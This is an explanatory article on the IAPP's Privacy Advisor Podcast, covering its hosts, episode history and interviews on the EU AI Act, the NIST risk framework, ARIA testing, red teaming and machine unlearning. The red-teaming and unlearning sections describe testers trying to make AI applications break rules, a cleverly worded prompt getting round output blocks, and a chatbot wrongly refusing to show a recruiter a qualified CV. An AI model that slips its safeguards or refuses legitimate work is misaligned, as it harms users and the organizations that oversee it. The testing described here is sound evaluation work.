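# The Privacy Advisor Podcast: the IAPP's interview show on privacy and AI governance

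## What the podcast is, who publishes it and who has hosted it

*The Privacy Advisor Podcast* is an interview show about privacy law, data protection and AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership and certification body, has published it since 2016. Angelique Carson, a staff journalist at the IAPP, started the show and hosted it until October 2020. Jedidiah Bracy, the IAPP's editorial director, has hosted it since. Most guests are company privacy officers, lawyers, regulators, legislators, academics or reporters. In the first years, they talked mainly about privacy careers and new data protection laws. Few episode titles mentioned AI before 2023, but about two in five did from 2023 to 2025.

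### The IAPP and AI governance

The IAPP is a not-for-profit association founded in 2000. It reports more than 70,000 members in 100 countries in the Apple Podcasts entry for Bracy's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*. Its members look after personal data at companies, public bodies and law firms. They work out what the law lets an employer do with customer or staff records, check new products before launch, answer people who want to see or delete their data, and deal with the aftermath of leaks. At a large company, a chief privacy officer usually leads this work.

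The association offers them conferences, training, news, books and exams. Someone who passes an exam may put letters such as CIPP/US after their name, and these often appear in the show's written notes. The IAPP says it takes no side on legislation. In an editor's note above an October 2026 column by Kris Klein in *Notes from the IAPP Canada*, it calls itself "policy neutral" and says it runs opinion pieces so that members can hear a broad range of views.

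The IAPP focused only on privacy for more than two decades. Around the end of 2024, it widened its mission to include AI governance, digital responsibility and cybersecurity law, according to the notes to a September 2025 episode of its *Privacy Advisor Podcast*. It had already hired Ashley Casovan to lead a new AI Governance Center by the time it widened its mission.

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks an organization uses to decide which AI systems to build or use and to manage their risks. For example, a company that wants software to sort job applications has to decide whether to buy it, find out which laws apply, test whether it treats some groups of applicants worse than others, name a person who can switch it off, and keep records in case a regulator asks for them. The IAPP's *Resources* page, which gives a fair idea of the daily work, offers a matrix for complying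 with the EU AI Act (the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI), trackers of AI laws around the world and in US states, and a framework of the skills the job requires.

Writers on AI policy also use "AI governance" to mean the control that governments and international bodies have over the technology as a whole. The podcast touches on that when a legislator is the guest, but it mainly covers the organizations that have to follow the rules.

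AI governance overlaps heavily with privacy work. Language models need huge quantities of data, much of it about people, while privacy law requires companies to collect as little personal data as they can and to use it only for a stated purpose. A privacy officer who already reviews new software for its use of personal data is an obvious person to ask when that software contains AI.

### Angelique Carson and the early show

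Carson edited *The Privacy Advisor*, the IAPP publication from which the podcast takes its name. In an article for the IAPP at the end of 2017, she described the show as a little experiment that her boss, Sam Pfeifle, had wanted, and admitted that she "really wasn't a podcast person" and did not know how to make one. A later IAPP round-up, *Top 10 podcasts privacy pros downloaded this year*, adds that she was slightly annoyed by the assignment and expected a weekly chore.

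Angelique Carson had a loose brief as host. In the notes to an episode of 22 April 2016, the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* (2016) set out to interview privacy professionals around the world about the news, the profession and anything else that came up. The guest on that episode was K Royal, who had been a registered nurse and then an attorney before she became a chief privacy officer. She talked about how that background helped her and how to make a privacy message stick. Royal later co-hosted the podcast Serious Privacy with Paul Breitbarth, and they had Carson on as a guest in *The Mother of the Privacy Podcast (with Angelique Carson)* (2022).

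Early episodes often covered careers and the EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was to apply from May 2018 and which many companies were not ready for. Carson's early round-up, *Miss some of our podcasts?*, led with the lawyer Phil Lee on how to prepare for it. The ten most popular episodes of 2017 included two with the consultant Chris Zoladz, one on why no one was ready for the GDPR and another on what to do about it. The list also included interviews with Rachel Tobac, who won a contest at the DEFCON hacker convention by persuading strangers on the telephone to give away details about their employers, and with two IAPP fellows on how to get a first job in privacy when employers want experience.

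Carson's article on those ten episodes is also the best evidence of how many people listened. She expected the podcast to reach 90,000 downloads by the end of 2017, and she gave listening figures for nine of the ten episodes. The most popular, in which Johnny Ryan of PageFair discussed how the GDPR would affect online advertising, had 2,382 listens. The ninth, with Tracy Ann Kosa on whether privacy professionals need a code of ethics, had 1,769. Downloads and listens are slightly different measures, but the figures suggest a trade audience of around 2,000 for a popular episode, which is small for a podcast but a fair number for a specialist profession. There is little recent evidence of the audience's size. The Apple Podcasts entry has 69 ratings, averaging 4.3 out of 5, but ratings are a poor guide to how many people listen.

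The show then focused more on news. In November 2018 an episode introduced a second program, *The Privacy Reporters*, in which Carson and Pfeifle would talk to journalists about the week's biggest privacy stories. On the main show, Carson covered California's new privacy law as legislators amended it, and congressional hearings on a federal privacy law. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, discussed his enforcement priorities with her.

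Jay Edelson, a lawyer who brings privacy class actions and a former guest on the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*, interviewed its host, Carson, for the 100th episode. He asked how she approached interviews, how the field had changed since she began reporting on it, and why she knew so little about pop culture. A directory entry for Bracy's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* dates the episode to 7 June 2019.

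The podcast was already covering AI under Carson, with a February 2020 episode on how to interpret the European Commission's new AI strategy. A month later, its focus shifted to the pandemic, with episodes on contact-tracing apps, phone location data and whether privacy mattered during the crisis. For the last of these, in April, Carson talked with three close friends who were privacy professionals in Washington.

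### The change of host in October 2020

Carson's last known episode of *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* came out on 9 October 2020. It was an interview with the journalists Julia Angwin and Surya Mattu about Blacklight, a tool that scans websites for hidden tracking. Eighteen days later, Bracy interviewed Alastair Mactaggart, the real estate developer behind Proposition 24, an upcoming California ballot measure on privacy.

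The IAPP's notes to the two episodes give no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that Carson changed jobs. *Angelique Carson*, a profile from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center in Colorado, describes her as a former IAPP editor and the director of content at Osano, which sells privacy compliance software. By April 2022 she was at another company, TerraTrue.

Bracy was already on staff at the IAPP, whose *Jedidiah Bracy* page includes notes he signed as editorial director as early as June 2020. Besides hosting the podcast, he oversees *The Privacy Advisor*, two sister publications, the daily newsletter, a set of regional digests, and a team that produces white papers, surveys, guidance and printed books. He also reports news, including stories in December 2023 about the last negotiations on the EU AI Act. Three days after the political deal, he had the journalist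 Luca Bertuzzi on the show to discuss it.

The same man can therefore report on a law, interview the people who negotiated it and publish guidance for those who must obey it. This makes for informed questions, but it also means that some interviews are partly publicity for IAPP products. Between November 2021 and January 2023, four episodes featured guests whose books the IAPP publishes: Jim Dempsey on cybersecurity law, Jason Cronk on privacy by design, Kalinda Raina on children's privacy and Lothar Determann on California law.

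### Format

Nearly every episode of the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* is a single interview, usually 25 to 50 minutes long. The Play Podcasts directory gives a median length of 40 minutes. In recent years the shortest episode was a 22-minute talk with Lord Holmes, a member of the UK House of Lords, and the longest was a 67-minute discussion of cybersecurity. Some episodes have two guests, and in others Bracy talks to colleagues from the IAPP's research team instead of outside guests. At the end of 2019, Carson brought back five of the year's most popular guests for one episode (Carson, 2019).

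Carson thought the art of interviewing was "getting out of the way and letting your guest tell their tale", provided the host had vetted the guest first. Bracy's episodes follow the same approach in a more formal tone. Under Bracy, "A discussion with" and the guest's name replaced titles like "Um, what just happened in Brazil?"

Many interviews take place at the IAPP's own conferences, where officials and politicians come to speak. Bracy interviewed the UK information commissioner, John Edwards, at a summit in Washington in 2022, two people involved in the AI Act negotiations at a congress in Brussels in 2023, and the Singapore-based lawyer Charmian Aw at an event in London in 2026. Holding interviews there presumably makes senior guests easier to get, but it also favors people the association already invites.

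The IAPP posts a short written introduction to each episode on iapp.org. When Carson was host, it often included a remark or two by the guest. Bracy's introductions mostly describe the guest's career and the topics, then close with a line such as "Here's what she had to say." They are useful for finding out what an episode covers, but give little sense of the guest's views.

Alex LaCasse, an IAPP staff writer who covers compliance technology, was the first guest host under Bracy. On 7 November 2025 he interviewed Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, and Andrew Burt, chief executive of Luminos, about their work in AI governance. The notes call him the podcast's first guest host, although Edelson had done much the same job for one episode in 2019.

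### How often it appears

Carson put out an episode of the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* roughly every two weeks. Bracy has put out closer to one a month, with long gaps. The counts below come from the podcast's episode lists and from directory entries.

| Year | Episodes | Titles that name AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23 | 0 |
| 2020 | 22 | 2 |
| 2021 | 15 | 1 |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 |
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
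| 2024 | 9 | 5 |
| 2025 | 13 | 4 |
| January to June 2026 | 7 | at least 2 |

Titles are a crude measure, because a talk about workplace privacy or robots may be partly about AI. But the jump in 2023 is clear enough, and it came before the IAPP formally widened its mission.

The podcast had released close to 200 episodes by June 2026. The 100th came out in June 2019, and at least 96 more followed. Play Podcasts lists 101 episodes "since 2019", about half the total.

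It is unclear whether The Privacy Advisor Podcast is still running. The latest known episode on its host site, about Canada's new AI strategy, is from 25 June 2026. If no episode has followed, the show had gone more than five months without one by early December 2026. Bracy also published nothing between 26 April and 28 October 2022 and then resumed, so the gap alone is not good evidence that the IAPP has ended the podcast.

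### Recurring guests

Six guests have returned at least once to discuss AI or digital law more broadly. Omer Tene was the IAPP's chief knowledge officer at his first appearance in the table and a partner at the law firm Goodwin by the later ones. Bracy tends to invite him around the turn of the year to review the past year or look ahead. Bertuzzi covered the AI Act from Brussels. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, was one of the two lawmakers who steered the act through Parliament, and Laura Caroli negotiated on behalf of the other, Brando Benifei. Reva Schwartz was a research scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Leong advises companies on the risks of their AI systems.

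| Guest | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Omer Tene | 18 December 2020; 20 January 2023; 13 December 2024; 9 January 2026 |
| Luca Bertuzzi | 16 December 2021; 11 December 2023 |
| Dragoș Tudorache | 1 December 2022; 16 November 2023 |
| Laura Caroli | 1 May 2024; 17 December 2025 |
| Reva Schwartz | 24 February 2023; 14 August 2024 |
| Brenda Leong | 13 November 2024; 7 November 2025 |

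## Interviews with people who make AI law or report on it

Three of the podcast's returning guests, Bertuzzi, Tudorache and Caroli, came on to talk about the EU AI Act. Six episodes between December 2021 and December 2025 dealt wholly or partly with the Act, from the early draft to the first attempt to amend it, and no other AI law had more than one episode.

The IAPP's episode pages have no transcripts, and their introductions contain little about the guests' views. The best written evidence of those views is what the guests wrote or told reporters around the same time.

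### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mostly have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Most AI falls into the lowest level and carries almost no new duties.

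An AI system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. A company that sells CV-sorting software to employers has to check it for bias, keep records, explain to customers how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it.

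General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, did not fit this scheme because people use the same model for thousands of purposes. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on these models to the Commission's draft, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The chapter has applied since August 2025.

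### From the first draft to the political deal

Bertuzzi was the guest on 16 December 2021. The AI Act, then an eight-month-old proposal, was one of five digital laws up for discussion, alongside bills on data sharing, online platforms and competition. In its introduction, the IAPP advised privacy professionals to watch all of them, even though some had little to do with privacy and many listeners were still grappling with the GDPR.

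By the next episode, on 1 December 2022, members of Parliament were working through more than 3,300 amendments to the AI Act. Bracy interviewed Tudorache in his Brussels office. As a co-rapporteur, Tudorache helped draft Parliament's position and negotiated on its behalf. Bracy's *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations* quotes him at length, almost certainly from the same conversation.

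Tudorache said the Act would leave 80 to 90 percent of AI activity alone, and called this "the only reasonable entry point by which to regulate AI." That figure is a politician's estimate for his own bill, and Bracy's article gives no basis for it. Tudorache did not want a definition of AI so broad that it took in nearly all software. The left in Parliament wanted companies to assess how their systems affect fundamental rights, and the right wanted them to list the benefits too, but he thought both sides accepted regulating by risk.

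Enforcement worried Tudorache more. Regulators were already short of resources, and he wanted a strong EU board with its own secretariat. He also wanted every member state to run at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The law includes the sandboxes, and each country should have one running by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament timeline.

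A year later, the Act nearly failed. Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law in closed meetings called trilogues. At one of these in November 2023, France and Germany asked to drop the planned rules on foundation models, the large models that the final Act calls general-purpose, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. The two countries argued that the rules would hurt European companies such as the French startup Mistral. Fortune (2023) reported that Italy sided with them, and that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, handled the company's lobbying.

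Bracy's guests on 16 November, days after the walkout, were Tudorache and Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German member Axel Voss. They discussed whether there would be a deal before the 2024 European elections. Both men also gave the IAPP one-on-one interviews at the same congress in Brussels, and the IAPP news report quotes them. Zenner said that right after the walkout he would have put the chances of a deal at "maybe 0% or 10%", but that he was now back to about even.

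Tudorache said the negotiators had three problems to solve: how far the police could use face recognition and similar tools in public places, how to divide enforcement between national and EU authorities, and what to do about foundation models, which was the hardest. He expected the trilogue on 6 December to decide the matter and had set aside the whole day and, if necessary, the night.

He was nearly right. The talks produced a deal on 8 December after two very long sessions. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, so France and Germany did not get those rules dropped entirely.

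Bertuzzi came back on 11 December to explain the deal and what would happen next. He had covered the trilogues for the news site Euractiv, and he was introduced as someone who had helped outsiders see into a process they could not follow. As a reporter, he could describe the bargaining without having to defend it. But the text was unfinished when he spoke, and officials were still negotiating the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, in January 2024.

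### How a negotiator explained the Act

Caroli, the lead technical negotiator for Tudorache's co-rapporteur Benifei, first appeared on the show on 1 May 2024, after the negotiations and before the Act's publication that July. According to the IAPP's introduction, she talked about how policymakers approached the Act, the obstacles they faced, how they tried to make it last as the technology changed, and how it "fundamentally differs" from the GDPR.

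The introduction does not include her view of the difference. The usual answer is that the AI Act is a product safety law. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia for an IAPP audience, describes it that way and calls the GDPR a law on fundamental rights. The GDPR determines whether an employer may use an applicant's data and gives the applicant rights over it, while the AI Act requires the company that built the CV-sorting software to make it safe to sell.

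The GDPR and the AI Act assign responsibility differently. The GDPR distinguishes between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it for them. The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. Speakers at an event described in FPF's *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay* seemed to agree that the Commission did not use the GDPR's roles in the AI Act because it was regulating products entering a market. The difference matters to a privacy officer who takes on AI work, because an employer that is a controller under the GDPR may be only a deployer under the AI Act.

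Caroli's later writing better shows what a negotiator can add to the legal text. To find out whether CV-sorting software discriminates by race, a company needs to know the race of some applicants, but the GDPR forbids most uses of such sensitive data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias, subject to strict safeguards. It was unclear whether this gave companies a new permission or only added conditions for those that already had permission under the GDPR.

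Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, says that Parliament wanted the second reading and that the Commission kept trying to insert the words "additional legal basis" until the end. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, states in its recitals that the original article "provides a legal basis". That sentence does not show that the institutions had fought over it. Caroli was on one side of the fight, and a Commission official might remember it differently.

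### Caroli and the Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, before the Act's high-risk rules had begun to apply, the Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus* introduces a 17 December episode in which Bracy asked Caroli, who by then no longer worked for Parliament, what she thought of the changes and how the negotiations would go. She had published her first reactions on the day of the proposal. That post is the closest thing to a written version of the interview, though she may have changed her mind on some points in the four weeks before the episode.

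The main change was a delay to the high-risk rules. They were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission wanted to wait until technical standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline after which the rules would apply anyway.

Standards matter because a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Caroli thought this delay was only part of the problem and put more of the blame on the member states. The Act could apply without standards because companies can show in other ways that they comply, but it needed national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had been slow to appoint them.

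Her first objection was that the Commission had put the delay in the same bill as several controversial changes. A separate bill to move the dates might have passed in a couple of months. If the package was late, the original rules would apply in August 2026 and lapse a few months later. She warned that the package could "go South very easily", noting that Parliament had needed almost nine months just to settle its negotiating position on an earlier omnibus about sustainability rules.

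Caroli also objected to the moving date. The Commission could bring the rules forward once the standards were ready, with six months' notice for Annex III uses and a year's notice for AI in regulated products. She wrote that if she were a company, she would do her best to delay the standards to get the latest possible date.

The negotiations went much as she had feared, though they finished in time. They collapsed on 28 April 2026 over how the Act should fit with product safety laws, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) reports that the negotiators reached agreement at 4:30 in the morning on 7 May, after about nine hours. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law entered into force on 27 July, which was six days before the original deadline.

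The final law has fixed dates, so her second objection no longer applies.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The company that sells CV-sorting software had a little over eight months to prepare when Caroli published her post. The Commission's plan would have given it up to two years, but the rules could have taken effect sooner, with six months' notice. It now has until 2 December 2027. It may still have to work without most of the standards, because by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

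Caroli also objected to a change on AI literacy. The original Act required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such knowledge. The final law keeps a weaker duty on companies, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Caroli lost on sensitive data, because the final law extends the permission to use it for detecting bias to other AI systems and to the organizations that deploy them, where strictly necessary.

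Opinions differ on how much the Omnibus changed apart from the dates. Caroli thought most of the proposed amendments would do little to lighten the burden on companies. Raposo (2026), who believes the Act overregulates, also calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. In April, more than forty civil society groups signed a letter against the Omnibus, arguing that it cut real protections, particularly on biometric identification and AI in schools. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports their letter but describes every concession as procedural.

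That description goes too far. The final law narrows the definition of a safety component, so that a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency no longer makes a product high-risk. It also adds a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Other countries

The podcast's interviews on AI policy outside the EU follow a similar pattern, with a single guest who usually helped to write the measure.

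Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, appeared on 2 August 2023. He had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights while working at the White House. The Blueprint was non-binding guidance that set out five principles for automated systems, with examples of good and bad uses. Bracy asked how it fitted with other guidelines and what professionals should know about it. By January 2025, the IAPP was telling listeners to expect a deregulatory approach from the new administration.

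Lord Holmes appeared on the podcast in March 2024, three days after the House of Lords gave his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill its second reading. It was a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law without government support. The bill lapsed that May, when Parliament closed for a general election, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025.

James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had played a large part in writing the state's privacy law and was working on an AI bill when Bracy interviewed him in January 2025. He also belonged to a group of more than 200 state lawmakers and officials who met to compare ideas on AI policy. The IAPP expected state AI bills to multiply that year because Congress was unlikely to act. Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's bill in May 2025, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. Colorado already had an AI law, but its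 legislature passed a sweeping rewrite of it in May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie.

Tene's episode of 9 January 2026 covered the year ahead in geopolitics, state laws on privacy and AI, children's safety and the EU's digital reforms. He advises companies and had no bill of his own to promote. The EU's changes to the AI Act are now law. When they took effect, the proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

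In June 2026, Bracy talked to Kris Klein, a lawyer who is also the IAPP's country leader for Canada. *All things Canadian digital policy* lists their subjects as the government's new AI for All strategy, a privacy bill (C-36) and an online safety bill (C-34). The strategy is a five-year plan to spread the use of AI and build up the Canadian industry, and it imposes no duties on companies. The law firm Fasken says in its bulletin *Canada's National AI Strategy* that the strategy's most important signal is the absence of a general AI law like the EU's. Canada had tried to pass one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the government now seems to prefer narrower laws. C-36 would replace the main privacy law for businesses, and C-34 would regulate some chatbots along with social media. Both were still bills in August 2026.

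### Which side the guests were on

Apart from Bertuzzi, every guest on the AI Act came from the European Parliament. Tudorache and Caroli had worked for years on the text they were explaining. Zenner, who worked for a member of Parliament, was more skeptical and called the Act "a shot in the dark" in Bracy's 2022 article. The podcast had no episode with anyone who negotiated for a member state, so listeners heard about the French and German objections of 2023 from two people who were trying to overcome them. It also had no episode with anyone from the Commission team that drafted the Act, a civil society critic of the Act, or an AI developer that had lobbied against the rules on foundation models.

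The IAPP's written coverage is broader. Bracy's 2022 article quotes Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital rights group, who feared that a narrow definition of AI would turn the Act into a "paper tiger". It also quotes Alberto Di Felice of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, who complained that companies would have only two years to comply once the Act became law. Di Felice, who was not a guest on the show, made probably the most accurate forecast in this material: "In two years, there's going to be zero harmonized standards." The Act entered into force in August 2024, and two years later there were none.

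The guests' forecasts were mixed. Tudorache gave the right date for the decisive trilogue. Caroli foresaw the rush over the Omnibus, but the legal gap she warned of did not occur. In January 2023, Tene thought a federal US privacy law still had a chance in the new Congress, but none passed. These episodes are most useful for learning what the people involved wanted and expected at the time. Anyone who needs to know what the law requires now should check the recording date first.

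Other outlets have asked critics the questions missing from these interviews. For Tech Policy Press, Jahangir interviewed researchers from the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute about the Omnibus, which civil society organizations had called the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history."

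## Interviews with people who assess and manage AI systems

A law such as the EU AI Act can require a company to check its hiring software for bias, but someone at the company has to work out how. Six episodes between February 2023 and March 2026 covered this kind of work. Reva Schwartz appeared in two and Brenda Leong in two, the second time with Andrew Burt. Jevan Hutson talked about removing personal data from trained models, and Erin Relford about privacy in robots.

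The guests and their colleagues also described most of these methods in government reports and articles.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Schwartz worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. She first came on the show on 24 February 2023, four weeks after NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, and Bracy asked her how organizations should approach the framework. It is a voluntary guide that a 2020 law directed NIST to write, according to the IAPP's *NIST's Reva Schwartz on the new AI Risk Management Framework*.

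The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. By that measure, CV-sorting software that crashes once a year may pose less risk than software that slightly lowers every older applicant's score.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A company governs by deciding who answers for AI risks, writing policies and seeing that staff follow them. It maps a system by working out the system's purpose, who will use it and whom it could harm. It then measures those risks with tests and other evidence, and manages them by deciding which matter most and whether to fix the system, limit its use or drop it. Governing covers the whole organization. The company applies the other three functions to one system at a time and may have to repeat them when the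 system changes.

The framework is general enough to suit any industry. It lists qualities to aim for, such as reliability, safety and fairness, but leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept. In *Using Privacy Infrastructure to Kickstart AI Governance*, Koerner and Narla (2025) call it a popular choice among US organizations but "challenging and onerous" to adopt. They add that the job often falls to privacy engineers who did not volunteer for it. Those engineers are close to the podcast's core audience.

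Version 1.0 of the framework was still current in August 2026, though NIST was revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how much the revision will change the parts on bias, which matter most for hiring. NIST has also added a companion document on generative AI and, in April 2026, a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

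### ARIA

Schwartz returned on 14 August 2024 to discuss Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST program she led. It develops ways to carry out the framework's "measure" function. According to the IAPP's *Assessing AI's risks and impacts*, the questions covered what the program entailed, how it would work and who would take part. NIST had announced ARIA that May and did not start its pilot until October, so she had no results to report.

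*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains why NIST wanted a new kind of test. Most AI tests ask a model a fixed set of questions and count the right answers. The count does not show whether people will notice a wrong answer, believe it or act on it. A model may also have seen the questions during training, which would make its score too high.

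ARIA tests each application at three levels:

1. In model testing, an engineer runs a script of prompts to check that the application does what its maker claims.
2. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
3. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire.

Annotators then read the conversations and answer set questions, such as whether the application broke a rule or gave out-of-date information. NIST combines their answers with the testers' ratings into a risk score from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst.

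Five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to a November 2025 report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The tasks were deliberately harmless, but each stood in for something more serious. Testers asked about television series without wanting spoilers, planned meals around dietary restrictions, or planned trips. An application that gives away a plot twist might also give away private information, and one that invents a landmark might invent other facts.

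One meal planner's results show why NIST wanted several kinds of test. It scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, and the highest of the three is its overall score. But the field testers' own ratings came to only 2.03, which means they were fairly happy with it.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers several possible reasons for the gap. Ordinary users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the model may do badly with scripted prompts, or the script may not have resembled real use. The high score also came from a small sample. The researchers had not yet measured uncertainty and declined to rank the models, so the pilot is better evidence about the method than about any product.

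ARIA continues, but NIST does not certify products through it. In August 2026, the agency published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft guide to help organizations design their own AI tests. It published a planning manual for ARIA-style tests in September. Schwartz seems to have left NIST. She is not among the pilot report's authors, and a later interview with her, *Beyond the Benchmark*, presents her work there as part of her past career.

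### Red teaming

Leong was a partner at the law firm Luminos.Law when she discussed red teaming on 13 November 2024. The practice comes from computer security, where companies pay people to break into their systems before criminals do. Bracy (2024) says in *AI red teaming strategy and risk assessments* that the interview covered what organizations should consider when using red teaming to assess risk before deployment.

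A company first has to decide which version of the system to attack, which harms worry it most and who will carry out the attacks. It also has to define what counts as a failure. In the ARIA pilot, an application could fail by releasing information it should have withheld or by withholding information it should have released. A recruitment chatbot, for example, fails if it reveals an applicant's home address or refuses to show a recruiter a qualified applicant's CV.

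The testers then try different attacks and keep the full conversations. Companies seldom publish their forms for recording the results, but NIST (2025) published the one from its pilot. Testers used it to record how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort the attacks took and whether the failures were obvious. They also recorded harmful results outside the planned scenario, which may be the most valuable because nobody was looking for them.

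Someone other than the attacker should judge the results, and this can be difficult. In one set of judgments from the NIST pilot, annotators found a broken rule in 185 cases, found none in 445, and could not tell in 111.

The company then ranks the failures by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could cause them. It might retrain the model, add a filter, restrict what the system can see or have a person check its output. Afterwards it should repeat the successful attacks and try some ordinary requests to make sure the fix has not made the system useless. If a serious failure remains, the company can delay the launch.

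Red teaming does not measure how often something will go wrong in normal use, because the testers are trying to make the system fail. An exercise that finds no problems does not prove that the system is safe either, since the testers may have lacked time or imagination.

In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke describe lawyers taking part in the testing. One reason to involve them is legal privilege, which can keep communications with a lawyer from an opponent in court. ITLawCo's *Securing AI with red teaming* describes a company where one team tests general performance and a legal team tests for problems such as bias and privacy violations. Privilege may encourage a company to look harder for faults, but it also gives the company a reason to share the findings with fewer people, even though engineers need the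 details to fix anything and a regulator or customer may want proof of testing.

Eichen and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign that regulators were coming to expect red teaming. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, two months after Leong's episode.

Alex LaCasse hosted her second episode in November 2025, after she had moved to ZwillGen. In *Guest pod*, LaCasse says he asked her and Burt about the strategies and tools they use in AI governance. Such tools typically list a company's AI systems, run standard tests, store the results and record who approved each system. They save time once a company has more systems than one person can track in a spreadsheet, but a person still has to choose the tests and decide what result is good enough.

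### Machine unlearning

Hutson runs the technology law clinic at the University of Washington's law school. On 10 March 2026 he explained machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. He had just written a law review article on it with two co-authors.

Deleting a record from a database is simple because the record sits in one place. But a model in training adjusts billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) a little at a time in response to everything in its training data. One person's CV may have slightly changed a great many of them, and deleting the CV from the company's files doesn't change them back. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, sort the techniques for removing this influence into three families.

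The first is structural removal, in which a company retrains all or part of the model without the data. A method called SISA reduces the computing power this takes by splitting the training data into separate pieces, training a small model on each and combining their predictions. With 20 equal pieces, a company that has to remove one CV retrains one small model on about a twentieth of the data. But the company has to build the system this way from the start and know which piece holds each CV. Retraining very large models this way still takes a lot of computing power.

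Approximate retraining adjusts the weights of the existing model. Training normally changes the weights to reduce the model's error on an example. One approximate method instead increases the error on the unwanted record, then trains the model a little on other data to preserve the rest of what it has learned. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books by replacing distinctive terms with generic ones and training the model briefly on the result. This took about one graphics-processor hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training.

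The third family, output suppression, only stops the model from revealing the data. A company can add an instruction, train the model to refuse certain requests or filter its answers. This takes little time or money, but the data still affects the model, and a cleverly worded prompt may get around the block.

Approximate methods can leave traces too. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a model to work out whether its training data included a particular record. Hutson and colleagues cite studies in which such attacks did better than chance even after unlearning. With SISA, anyone who can compare the model before and after a deletion may be able to tell whose data the company removed.

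Hutson and colleagues are lawyers and a researcher in information studies, and their technical account has at least one mistake. They say the Harry Potter experiment used "Fisher-scrubbing", a technique that adds random noise to selected weights, but the procedure they describe replaces terms. Hutson repeated the label in an interview for *Discovery*, a podcast from the University of Washington School of Law. The mistake does not affect the legal argument, but the original studies are a better source for engineers.

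### The right to erasure

The legal question is whether any of this satisfies the right to erasure. The EU's top court established a right to be forgotten in a 2014 case against Google, and the EU later wrote it into Article 17 of the GDPR, as Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) recounts. Article 17 does not define erasure for an AI model, according to Tech Policy Press's *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*.

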